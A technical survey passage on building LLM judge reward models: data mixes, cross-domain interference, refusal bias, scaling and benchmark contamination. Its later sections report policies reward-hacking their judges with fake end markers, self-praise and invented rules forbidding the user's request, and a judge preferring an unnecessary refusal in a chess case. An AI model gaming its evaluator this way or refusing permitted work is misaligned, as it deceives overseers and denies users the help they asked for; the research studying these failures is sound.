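| RM-R1 | 72,146 | 47,682 reasoning (29,682 Magpie, 10,000 Math-Step-DPO, 8,000 Code-Preference-Pairs); 17,755 chat (8,504 OffsetBias, 7,221 HelpSteer2, 2,030 Magpie); 6,709 safety (WildGuard) |
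| DeepSeek-GRM | 237,000 | MATH, UltraFeedback, OffsetBias, Skywork-80K, HelpSteer2 and internal data, with no counts by source |
| Reward Reasoning Model | About 420,000 | 80,000 Skywork-80K; 80,000 Tülu 3; 80,000 labeled by GPT-4o; 180,000 with checked answers |
| TIR-Judge | About 26,000 | Math, reasoning and instruction pairs with checked labels; human-labeled pairs from HelpSteer3, Safe-RLHF and others |
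| RM-OPD | 74,086 | 25,000 math; 24,201 code; 24,885 safety |

RM-R1's mix is 66% reasoning, 25% chat and 9% safety. J1's mix is 77% WildChat prompts and has no separate safety data, while RM-OPD has no general chat data. These proportions seem to depend more on which datasets were available than on experiments with different ratios. For example, the 18,000 math and code pairs that Chen and colleagues added to RM-R1's mix partly replaced the flawed Magpie Ultra pairs they had removed.

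### From the pool to the batches

A source's share of the pool is its share of the stored pairs. Its share of the batches depends on how often training draws from it. The Reward Reasoning Model shows how far apart the two can be. According to *Reward Reasoning Model*, training drew from the four sources in a ratio of 5:1:1:1 for the 32-billion-parameter judge, and in a ratio of 5:1:1 for the 7-billion-parameter judge, which got no checked pairs:

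| Source | Pairs | Share of pool | Share of batches, 32B | Share of batches, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-80K | 80,000 | 19% | 62.5% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 preferences | 80,000 | 19% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| Tülu 3 prompts labeled by GPT-4o | 80,000 | 19% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| Checked answers | 180,000 | 43% | 12.5% | 0% |

After 128,000 examples, the 32B judge has trained on each Skywork pair once on average. It has also trained on 16,000 examples from each of the other sources, which is 20% of each Tülu set and 9% of the checked pairs. Training therefore draws a given Skywork pair about 11 times as often as a given checked pair. Doubling the number of checked pairs would add variety without increasing the number of checked examples the judge trains on, because they would still make up one-eighth of the batches.

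A single source can contain several domains, so setting the ratio between sources doesn't set the ratio between domains. About 36% of Skywork-80K is math, so Skywork's math pairs make up roughly 23% of the 32B judge's batches and 26% of the 7B judge's. The 7B judge therefore trained on plenty of math even though it had no checked pairs. By the same calculation, Skywork's WildGuard pairs are only about 5% of the 32B judge's batches. A builder who wants to control the domain mix has to sort the pairs by domain within each source before setting the ratios.

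One domain can influence training more than the others even when each supplies the same number of prompts. In RM-OPD, Su and colleagues drew equal numbers of math, code and safety prompts, but the judge wrote much longer judgments on math. Math accounted for 63% of its tokens, code for 22% and safety for 15%. Whether this matters depends on the training objective. The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens in each rollout before averaging over rollouts, so a long judgment counts as much as a short one. If the objective instead averages over all the tokens in a batch, math gets more than four times the weight of safety.

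Su and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each domain's training signal by its intended share divided by its actual share of tokens. With a target of one third each, the multipliers are 0.53 for math, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety.

Difficulty also changes the balance. Suppose the judge has a pass rate of 90% on math pairs and 70% on chat pairs. With 8 rollouts per group, 57% of math groups and 94% of chat groups would contain both right and wrong verdicts. In a batch split evenly between the two domains, only 38% of these useful groups would be math, and that share would keep falling if the judge improved faster on math than on chat.

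### What math pairs teach a judge about other domains

The best way to measure transfer between domains is to remove one domain's pairs and retrain the same judge. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek did this with all the data from MATH, for the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM and a 16-billion-parameter version. Accuracy on RewardBench was:

| Judge | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
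|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, full mix | 94.1% | 78.3% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 86.0% |
| 27B, without MATH | 96.1% | 70.4% | 85.3% | 82.5% | 83.0% |
| 16B, full mix | 90.8% | 74.3% | 84.7% | 81.8% | 82.9% |
| 16B, without MATH | 95.0% | 63.4% | 76.9% | 74.3% | 77.4% |

The math data helped most on difficult chat, by 7.9 points for the larger judge and 10.9 for the smaller one. It added only 1.3 points on reasoning for the larger judge. These results agree with Saha and colleagues' ablation of EvalPlanner, in which training on MATH alone improved both difficult chat and safety. A habit of checking each response closely could carry over from math to difficult chat, where many questions include a polished response that misses the request.

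By contrast, accuracy on ordinary chat fell by 2.0 points for the larger judge and 4.2 for the smaller one when the mix included MATH. The test has only 358 such pairs, so the differences are about 7 and 15 pairs. Still, the drop appears in both judges, and a judge that has learned to look for errors might well do worse when the better answer is simply the more pleasant one.

The DeepSeek ablation removed MATH, one of the sources of questions with checkable answers that Liu and colleagues used to train the judge to score single responses as correct or incorrect. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from less practice at that task, or from having less data overall. Replacing the MATH pairs with the same number of chat pairs would have isolated the effect of the domain.

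Su and colleagues built up their mix one domain at a time, using GRPO on an R1-distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Each score below is an average over four benchmarks in that domain:

| Training data | Math | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 62.9% | 59.9% |
| Math | 83.9% | 68.6% | 56.3% |
| Math and code | 84.7% | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Math, code and safety | 81.8% | 71.8% | 75.2% |

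Training on math pairs alone raised this judge's accuracy on code by 5.6 points. Adding 24,201 code pairs raised it by only another 1.9 points, so much of what the judge learned about code seems to have been general skill at checking reasoning. Math and code training lowered accuracy on safety by about 4 points, and it improved only when safety pairs were added, by more than 19 points.

Adding math data therefore improved safety judgments in some of these experiments and worsened them in others. DeepSeek-GRM's training mix included safety pairs whether or not it included MATH, and EvalPlanner started from a 70-billion-parameter model that already judged safety fairly well. Su and colleagues' judge was smaller and started out much weaker on safety. A strong judge may need only practice at comparing responses, but a weak one also has to learn which requests are harmful, which competition problems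 can't teach.

Training on math, code and safety taught this judge little about general chat, so a builder who wants a judge for letters and stories still needs training pairs of that kind. On RM-Bench's chat pairs with matching styles, the untrained model scored 59.4%, the judge trained on all three domains 58.1%, and the judge that Su and colleagues merged from specialists 61.0%. Out of 387 comparisons, the mixed judge got about 5 fewer right than the untrained model, and the merged judge about 6 more. On RMB's creative writing, the merged judge was better than the mixed one at picking the best response from a list (52.3% against 47.0%) but worse on ordinary pairs (65.0% against 67.7%).

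### Comparisons between finished judges

Judges trained on different mixes may score differently for other reasons, such as size, but papers often compare them as if the mix explained their scores. The 32B Reward Reasoning Model was right on 90.7% of RewardBench's safety pairs and the 7B version on 80.7%. Their mixes differed, but the only source used for the 32B model alone consists of questions with checkable answers. The larger model's size is a much more likely explanation for its 10-point lead.

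Scores for the same judge also vary between papers. Chen and colleagues report 85.2% on RewardBench's safety pairs for the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge based on Qwen. Su and colleagues tested the released model with their own prompt and settings and got 88.1%. This 2.9-point gap is as large as many effects that builders attribute to their domain mix.

### How domains interfere

When a judge trains on several domains, every update changes the same parameters. Suppose the mix contains only math and safety, with weights $\lambda_m$ and $\lambda_s$, and let $g_m$ and $g_s$ be the gradients of the two losses. After a small step of size $\eta$, the math loss falls by about

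$$\eta\left(\lambda_m \lVert g_m \rVert^2 + \lambda_s\, g_m \cdot g_s\right).$$

The first term is the contribution of the math pairs, and the second is the side effect of the safety pairs. Safety training helps with math if the dot product is positive and undoes some of the progress if it is negative. With equal weights, gradients of length 1 and a dot product of −0.4, the improvement is proportional to 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the safety gradient were three times as long in the same direction, the sum would be 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the judge would get worse at math despite training on math pairs.

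Su and colleagues use a general version of this formula to explain why the math score in their experiment fell by about 3 points when they added safety pairs to the mix. They infer the conflict from benchmark scores and don't measure the gradients. The judge they trained by GRPO on math alone averaged 83.9% in this experiment, but their math specialist, also trained by GRPO on math, averaged 86.9%. Because two math-only judges differed by 3 points, a 3-point drop after adding safety pairs is weak evidence of interference. The averages also rest partly on small tests, with 90 math pairs from JudgeBench and 183 math prompts from RewardBench 2.

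Liu and colleagues saw more severe interference when they trained DeepSeek-GRM with too small a drift penalty. The judge tended to collapse on a few benchmark subsets, such as RewardBench's ordinary chat and RMB's harmlessness pairs, and became biased toward other domains. They tried coefficients of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08, and chose 0.08 as the most stable.

The average reward can hide such a collapse. If harmlessness pairs are 5% of the batches and the judge's accuracy on them falls from 80% to 50%, the overall average drops by 1.5 points. A gain of 2 points on everything else outweighs this drop, so the training curve keeps rising. The builder needs a separate curve for each domain, measured on pairs held out from training.

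A strong penalty isn't always necessary. Chen and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 for RM-R1, and their 32-billion-parameter judge still improved on RewardBench's safety pairs and fell only from 95.8% to 95.3% on ordinary chat. They had started from a finished chat model and first trained it to imitate written judgments. Liu and colleagues started DeepSeek-GRM from a model without chat training and relied on the penalty to keep its output in the right format. Some of the collapse may therefore have been a formatting failure on certain kinds of prompt.

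Scalar reward models trained on the same mix can fail in a different place. Liu and colleagues trained two on DeepSeek-GRM's pairs, leaving out only the single-response ratings. Accuracy on RMB's pairs was:

| Model (27B) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | 80.5% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-BTRM (scalar) | 83.0% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-PairRM (scalar) | 83.3% | 55.5% |

The scalar models were slightly better at judging helpfulness but close to chance on harmlessness. DeepSeek-GRM's training on roughly one million general instruction examples may have helped it recognize harmful requests, so its written reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Either way, a data mix that works for a scalar model may not work for a judge, and vice versa.

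### Safety pairs and refusals

When most safety prompts are harmful, the refusal is usually the better response, so safety data can teach a judge to favor refusals everywhere. Math and code pairs can't correct this because they rarely contain refusals. Correcting it requires harmless prompts on which the refusal is the worse response. These need to make up about half of the safety data before always preferring refusals earns no more reward than guessing.

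RM-OPD's safety set combines pairs for harmful requests with pairs that penalize unnecessary refusals. Of the 24,885 pairs, 16,129 come from WildGuard, directly or through Skywork-80K, and the rest come from a safety subset of HH-RLHF. Su and colleagues don't report how many pairs are of each type, although the ratio between the two types probably matters more than the total.

In one of their test cases, a user asks for "the best way of destroying my opponent in chess". One response refuses and recommends sportsmanship. The other advises the user in one line to control the center, develop pieces and attack decisively. The judge trained on the full mix chose the refusal because it dealt with the user's "negative intent", even though its training data included the pairs meant to discourage unnecessary refusals. The judge merged from specialists chose the advice. One case can't establish how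 common either error is, but it does show that training on such pairs doesn't guarantee that a judge will reject unnecessary refusals.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a judge handles safety data. A judge that always prefers refusals scores 100% on harmful prompts and 0% on harmless ones, so its overall score depends mainly on how many of each the benchmark contains. Builders should measure accuracy on the two groups separately.

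The model that writes judgments for the judge to imitate can also bias it. For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the judgments first, then had o3 redo the roughly 25% that were wrong. They chose this order because they found Claude more attentive to safety, while o3 was better on hard tasks but tended to put helpfulness ahead of safety. If o3 had written all the judgments, the judge might have learned to favor helpfulness over safety too, the opposite of the fault in the chess case.

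### One mixed run or several specialists

Instead of training one judge on everything, a builder can train a separate judge for each domain and then merge them. RM-OPD does this with on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's assessment of the student's own writing:

1. GRPO trains three specialists from the same starting model, one each for math, code and safety.
2. A student, also from that starting model, writes judgments on pairs from all three domains.
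3. The specialist for the pair's domain reads each judgment and computes how likely it would have been to write each word.
4. Training raises the probability of words that the specialist finds more likely than the student does, and lowers the probability of words that it finds less likely.

The signal for each word is $\log q - \log p$, where $q$ is the specialist's probability and $p$ the student's. It is +0.69 for a word with $q = 0.6$ and $p = 0.3$, and −1.39 for a word with $q = 0.1$ and $p = 0.4$. GRPO instead gives every word in a judgment the same advantage. The last stage doesn't use the preference labels, so a wrong label can affect the student only through its effect on a specialist's training.

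Each specialist's prompt also includes criteria that the student's prompt leaves out. The math criteria require solving the problem before comparing the responses, and the safety criteria state that a refusal isn't automatically safer. The student therefore moves toward the judgments a well-instructed specialist would write.

Su and colleagues compared the merged judge with one trained by GRPO on the same mixed pairs. In the last row of this table, each domain's specialist takes only the tests in its own domain:

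| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: average of 16 tests | Qwen2.5-7B: RMB safety | R1-distilled 7B: average of 16 tests | R1-distilled 7B: RMB safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 78.4% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| Mixed GRPO | 71.5% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| RM-OPD | 75.4% | 73.9% | 76.1% | 72.2% |
| Separate specialists | 77.4% | 79.0% | 75.1% | 66.2% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the mixed run fell 6 points short of the specialists, which is better evidence of interference than the 3-point drop in math. On RMB's 7,064 safety pairs, mixed training left the judge 6 points worse than no training, while the safety specialist improved slightly. Merging recovered only a small part of that loss. But with the R1-distilled model, the mixed judge beat the safety specialist on the same pairs, and the merged judge was well ahead of both. Interference evidently depends on the starting model, so a conflict found in one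 judge may not appear in another.

RM-OPD beat mixed GRPO by 4.0 and 3.3 points on average, but not all of this comes from keeping the domains separate. With the R1-distilled model, RM-OPD's merged judge averaged 79.5% on 12 tests, and the mixed GRPO judge averaged 76.2%. Removing the specialists' written criteria lowered the merged judge's score by 1.7 points, and removing the correction for judgment length lowered it by 1.9. The mixed judge had no such criteria, and nothing in the description of its training suggests it had the length correction. If the two effects add up, they account for the whole 3.3-point lead.

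The evidence for the length correction is also uneven. Without it, the average for code fell by 3.4 points, but 2.4 of those came from JudgeBench, where the judge got 7 fewer of the 73 pairs right. On the 8,866 code pairs from the Themis project, the largest code test, accuracy was 0.2 points higher without the correction.

Merging requires four training runs, compared with one for a mixed judge. The specialists must share the student's token vocabulary, and the builder needs access to their token probabilities, which rules out most commercial models. Each pair also goes to only one specialist, based on its source dataset. If a request for code that steals passwords came from a code dataset, it would go to the code specialist, which might prefer the program that works.

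It takes fewer resources to have one judge follow different procedures for different prompts, as RM-R1 does by writing rubrics for chat and its own solutions for reasoning tasks. This lets the judge learn to weigh correctness heavily in math without applying the same standard to a poem, though training updates can still conflict.

### Training in stages or all at once

A builder can also train on the domains in sequence. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade trains a policy this way, starting with human preferences and then using separate stages for domains such as math and code. It reports that later stages rarely undid earlier gains. This may not hold for judges, which compare answers rather than write them. In Su and colleagues' experiment, training a judge on math alone lowered its safety accuracy by 3.7 points, so putting math last would be risky unless the math stage also included some safety pairs.

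DeepSeek-GRM's training stages differ by type of task rather than by domain. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on about 1,070,000 general instruction examples and 186,000 written judgments. Without the general examples, its average on four benchmarks at the end of that stage fell from 68.8% to 63.3%, and its PPE Correctness score fell from 59.6% to 51.5%, barely above guessing. General examples therefore matter a lot for a judge built from a model without chat training, but a finished chat model already has much of this preparation.

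URPO (Unified Reward and Policy Optimization), a 2025 method, trains one model as both policy and judge in a single GRPO loop over three kinds of data. The model earns reward for agreeing with the labels on preference pairs and for solving problems with known answers. For open-ended prompts, it writes several responses and scores them itself, and those scores become the reward.

When one model serves as both policy and judge, practice at either solving problems or judging solutions can improve the other. The model's biases as a judge can also shape its writing, a risk that a separate judge avoids. If it overrates long emails, it will reward itself for writing them, and only the preference pairs can correct this. The share of preference pairs in the batches therefore affects the quality of the model's writing as well as its verdicts.

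Most builders can reasonably start with one mixed run and plot a separate accuracy curve for each domain. If one domain lags, they can raise its share of the batches or correct for judgment length before training specialist judges. To test whether specialists would help, they can train one on the lagging domain and check whether its lead over the mixed judge is larger than the difference between two runs of the same mix.

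## How much data is needed and how datasets are compared

A judge trained on a small set of pairs can outscore one trained on a much larger set. J1's 70B judge, trained on 22,000 pairs, averages 69.6% over the two halves of PPE. DeepSeek-GRM, trained on 237,000, averages 62.2%. Whitehouse and colleagues credit their training method and the quality of their pairs, and point out that J1 used a tenth of the data. The two judges also differ in size and starting model, though, and their comparison includes other models that make the number of pairs look much less important:

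| Model | Pairs used to train it as a judge | PPE average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 65.8% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | None | 68.6% |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 22,000 | 67.9% |
| J1 70B | 22,000 | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B | 237,000 | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-BTRM 27B (scalar) | 237,000 | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 55.5% |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 22,000 | 54.1% |
| J1 8B | 22,000 | 59.8% |
| ArmoRM 8B (scalar) | 1,000,000 | 60.9% |

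J1's starting model scored 3.6 points higher than the finished DeepSeek-GRM, so J1's training accounts for only 3.8 of the 7.4 points between the two judges. The 8B version of J1, trained on the same 22,000 pairs, scored below DeepSeek-GRM, and that comparison alone could make DeepSeek-GRM's larger dataset look better. The R1-distilled model came within a point of J1 without training on any pairs as a judge, because it had learned to reason from 800,000 of DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions.

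EvalPlanner and J1 trained on the same pairs, but EvalPlanner used DPO and J1 used GRPO. J1 scores 1.7 points higher at 70B and 5.7 points higher at 8B. At 8B, J1 finished 4.3 points above the untrained Llama and EvalPlanner 1.4 points below it. This comparison is useful for judging the training method, but it can't show whether the pairs are good, since both judges trained on them. It also shows that judges trained on the same data can differ by several points. The two DeepSeek models, which trained on nearly the same pairs, are 5.3 points apart.

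To compare the datasets, someone would have to train the same Llama model with GRPO once on J1's pairs and once on 22,000 random pairs from DeepSeek-GRM's mix. Nobody seems to have published that experiment.

### Accuracy as the number of pairs grows

There also seems to be no published curve of a GRPO judge's accuracy against the number of distinct pairs in its training set. The nearest thing comes from Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge to compare short stories from Reddit and tested it at intervals. A 32-billion-parameter model, which they call Gold, supplied the labels for both training and testing. With 16 comparisons per step, the judge's progress was:

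| GRPO steps | Comparisons used | Agreement with Gold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59.7% |
| 50 | 800 | 61.5% |
| 100 | 1,600 | 64.5% |
| 150 | 2,400 | 68.7% |
| 200 | 3,200 | 71.5% |
| 250 | 4,000 | 79.2% |
| 300 | 4,800 | 82.3% |

The judge improved by 22.6 points after using about a ninth of the available comparisons, and it was still improving. This supports the idea that a few thousand pairs can be enough in a narrow domain with a consistent labeler. But the number of updates grows with the number of comparisons, so we can't separate their effects from the table alone. Six passes over the first 800 comparisons might have worked nearly as well.

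Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained scalar reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a larger, 70-billion-parameter reward model. Each trained model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and the 70B model scored the picks. Their gain over an average response grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

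Their explanation treats training as a search for good responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which perhaps a share $p$ is relevant to a new prompt. If response quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy that learns only from these comparisons can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}.$$

With $p$ = 1%, the limit is 3.5σ for 22,000 comparisons and 4.1σ for 237,000, so nearly eleven times as much data raises it by 18%. The theory also implies that a policy trained on the reward model's scores should drift further from its starting point only as the logarithm of $M$ grows. A policy that drifts further than this risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

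On the fitted curve, increasing the data from 600 to 22,000 comparisons gives 62% of the improvement available by 300,000. The exact shape of the curve is less certain than the diminishing returns. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), while straight-line growth fitted badly (0.571). The pattern also held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, although this noise mostly affects close comparisons, where a wrong label matters least.

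Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. Their smallest set covers two prompts and gives the reward model one update, while the largest covers 1,000 prompts and gives it 500 updates. Some of the curve therefore reflects longer training, as with the story judge. The experiment also doesn't show whether it is better to collect many pairs for each prompt or one pair for each of many prompts.

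Adding more pairs doesn't help if they are poor. When Liu and colleagues at Skywork trained a reward model on nearly every popular public preference dataset combined, it did worse than one trained on their curated mix. Earlier, in 2024, they had used manual inspection and several language models to filter Skywork-80K down to 66,000 pairs. RewardBench accuracy rose from 92.5% to 94.9% for the 8B model and from 93.8% to 96.3% for the 27B model. Adding 20,000 selected pairs from previously discarded Magpie data raised accuracy by about another half point. They withheld these models, partly because they couldn't tell whether the higher scores came from better rewards or from overfitting to RewardBench.

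### When training prompts match the benchmark

Contamination, the overlap between training and test data, does the most damage when a prompt has one right answer. A judge trained on the divisor problem may pick the correct response in a test pair by matching the memorized answer, 24, without solving the problem. Training on the landlord email helps less, because the test will contain different emails.

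The best-known overlap between reward-model training data and a benchmark is between the Magpie Ultra part of Skywork-80K and RewardBench. On their leaderboard, RewardBench's maintainers flagged models trained on Skywork-80K. They suspected that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, which wrote the Magpie Ultra prompts, on some of the same text. Overlap could also come from RewardBench prompts that derive from Alpaca, a widely used training set.

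Liu and colleagues ran the maintainers' script, which looks for shared sequences of 7 to 13 words, on several datasets:

| Dataset | Training prompts that match | RewardBench prompts matched |
|---|---|---|
| 700K mix | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork-80K, first version | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork-80K, version 0.2 | 445 | 460 |

Version 0.2 has 92% fewer matching training prompts, but the remaining ones still match about 15% of the benchmark. Some of these matches may be stock phrases. Removing every matching pair left the scores almost unchanged.

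The slight rise in scores after the first cleaning is weak evidence that the overlap was harmless. Liu and colleagues suggest that the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's preferences. Those pairs also came from the part of the dataset with the stray turn marker, so removing them may have helped for that reason. Unlike the original training, the retraining used a validation set to decide when to stop. The gains were only 0.5 and 0.6 points and could be chance.

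The blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* argues that the Skywork team, whatever its intentions, knew how to select existing data to do well on a popular benchmark. A word-matching script can't detect this kind of fitting to the benchmark, because a builder can try many data mixes and keep the one that scores highest without copying any prompts.

Word matching also misses paraphrases. "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" and "Find the number of positive divisors of 360" share no run of more than two words. Conversely, word matching can flag unrelated prompts, such as two that both begin with the eight words "Write a short story about a man who". *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) deals with such false alarms by requiring prompts that aren't identical to share something specific, such as a title, a named person or a long source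 text, as well as a matching sequence. This removed 27 of 12,999 prompts.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more thorough check for overlap between policy training data and benchmarks. NVIDIA looked for shared word sequences and similar meaning, then used a language model to classify each match as a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer or method, or only a similar style. The check removed 20,671 examples, which were only 0.09% of the training data but matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions. The share of benchmark questions affected is therefore the more useful figure to report.

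The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists some known overlaps between UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA, between NuminaMath and MATH, and between WildChat and several safety tests. The WildChat overlap matters for judges because WildChat supplied prompts for both J1 and HelpSteer3.

For RM-NLHF, Wang and colleagues chose benchmarks released no more than a month before the starting model, so that the model was unlikely to have trained on them. This is a weaker safeguard if a new benchmark reuses old prompts, and it doesn't prevent overlap with pairs collected later to train the judge.

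### Data that resembles the test

A dataset can be free of copied prompts and still have an advantage on certain benchmarks because its labels rest on the same kind of evidence:

| Training pairs | Similar benchmark | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Math and code pairs with checked answers | PPE Correctness, JudgeBench | The correct response wins |
| Chatbot Arena votes | PPE Preference | Visitors to the same site chose the winner |
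| Answers to altered requests | RewardBench's difficult chat | The losing response answers a different request |

J1's MATH pairs closely resemble the first group, since PPE Correctness also includes problems from MATH. Nearly all of the 70B judge's improvement on PPE was on the correctness half, which an average of the two halves doesn't show. J1 beats the scalar DeepSeek-BTRM on that average, but it would fall behind if correctness counted for less than about a quarter of the score instead of half.

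Rankings can also reverse from one benchmark to another. Skywork's 27B reward model beat ArmoRM on RewardBench, 93.8% to 90.8%, but averaged 55.6% on PPE, where ArmoRM averaged 60.9%. The Skywork model picked the correct solution in only 46.2% of PPE's MATH pairs, worse than guessing. Its preference for elaborate answers or a mistake in running the model might explain this. Either way, a builder who chose a dataset by RewardBench score would have been badly misled about how well the resulting model judges math.

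### The gold-standard judge study

Even a well-matched benchmark contains a fixed set of responses, whereas training keeps changing a policy's responses to increase its reward. Malik and colleagues observe that progress on reward model benchmarks hasn't brought matching progress in the models trained with those reward models.

In a study published in March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, followed judges from their training data through to the policies they trained:

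1. They chose gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight reasoning model, as the gold-standard judge. By definition, its scores were the truth in this experiment. It scored responses from the Tülu 3 data from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples.
2. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores. Some output only a score. Others first imitated gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO.
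3. Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained with GRPO on the smaller judges' scores, using about 117,000 other Tülu 3 prompts.
4. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

The judges' GRPO reward fell with the squared distance between their score and the gold score. A judge that gave 6 when the gold score was 8 earned (81 − 2²)/81 ≈ 0.95. GRPO mainly taught the judges to produce readable output, reducing malformed judgments from 5–10% after imitation alone to less than 1%.

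The table compares the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b (0 is chance and 100 is perfect) with what happened to the gold scores of the policies they trained:

| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, score only, with gold-written rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Collapsed |
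| 4B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b did not predict how the policies trained against it would turn out. The judge with rubrics agreed most often, yet its policies collapsed. Adding written reasoning to the 4B judge's training data raised agreement by only 0.8 points, which most builders would attribute to chance, but it completely changed how the policies scored. Training reward did not predict the outcome either, since nearly all the policies earned close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them. Larger score-only judges delayed the collapse, but neither they nor a drift penalty prevented it.

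The rising scores were misleading too. Under the reasoning judges, the policies' scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge and found the same trick throughout. For example, the policy refused to write a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, citing platform rules against writing essays. It then output a fake end-of-response marker, text praising the refusal, and an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The gold-standard judge treated the rule as real and gave the refusal a 9.

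The judge's prompt already contained safeguards against such tricks, because Liu and colleagues had seen similar ones in early trials. Several more fixes failed. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which scores Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended prompts. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5. The result was similar with a judge that compared two responses, where a policy made up extra requirements so that the other response seemed to miss them.

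Both kinds of judge therefore ended up rewarding bad answers. Bad answers from policies trained with score-only judges got high scores from their own judge but not from gpt-oss-120b, while those from policies trained with the best reasoning judges got high scores from both. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning is essential for an effective judge. The results could also mean that a judge that imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning picks up its weaknesses too, so the same bad answers get high scores from both. No people rated the answers, but a user who wanted an essay is unlikely to have been satisfied with them.

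The training data probably contained few or no made-up policies or fake end markers, because other models wrote the responses before this training began. Another 164,000 ordinary responses probably wouldn't help. A builder could instead save responses from the policy model as it trains, have people label the suspicious ones, and retrain the judge on them. Liu and colleagues similarly recommend adversarial training, along with combining several judges.

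### Less accurate judges that train better policies

Raychev and colleagues' results at first seem to contradict the March study. Their reasoning judges, trained with GRPO, agreed with Gold more often than judges fine-tuned to output only a verdict. But policies trained to write stories reached better peak results with the verdict-only judges in 7 of 8 matched settings. The average lead was 126 points on the Elo rating scale, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons.

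The two studies are more consistent than their main results suggest. The reasoning judges in the story experiment were trained with GRPO alone, and judges trained that way also failed in the March study. The gold judge gives verdicts without reasoning. In both studies, then, the policies that did best had learned from the judges that worked most like the model scoring them. When Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen model compare some of the stories, the policies trained with verdict-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, close to even.

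The 4B reasoning judge agreed with Gold on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Highly rated policies also didn't necessarily write varied stories. In one setting, 94% of the best-rated policy's stories opened with the same line.

Benchmark accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between two datasets if the judge will train a policy, given these results and R-Align's finding that equally accurate judges can train very different policies. The direct test is to train a policy with each judge and have people read the policies' outputs, but each full policy run with a reasoning judge in the March study took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs.

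A cheaper test is to have each judge pick the best of many responses from the intended policy and ask people to compare the winners. This should show whether a judge prefers long or flattering answers. It won't reveal exploits that the policy hasn't learned yet, and in the March study the gold scores rose sharply only after 700 steps or more.
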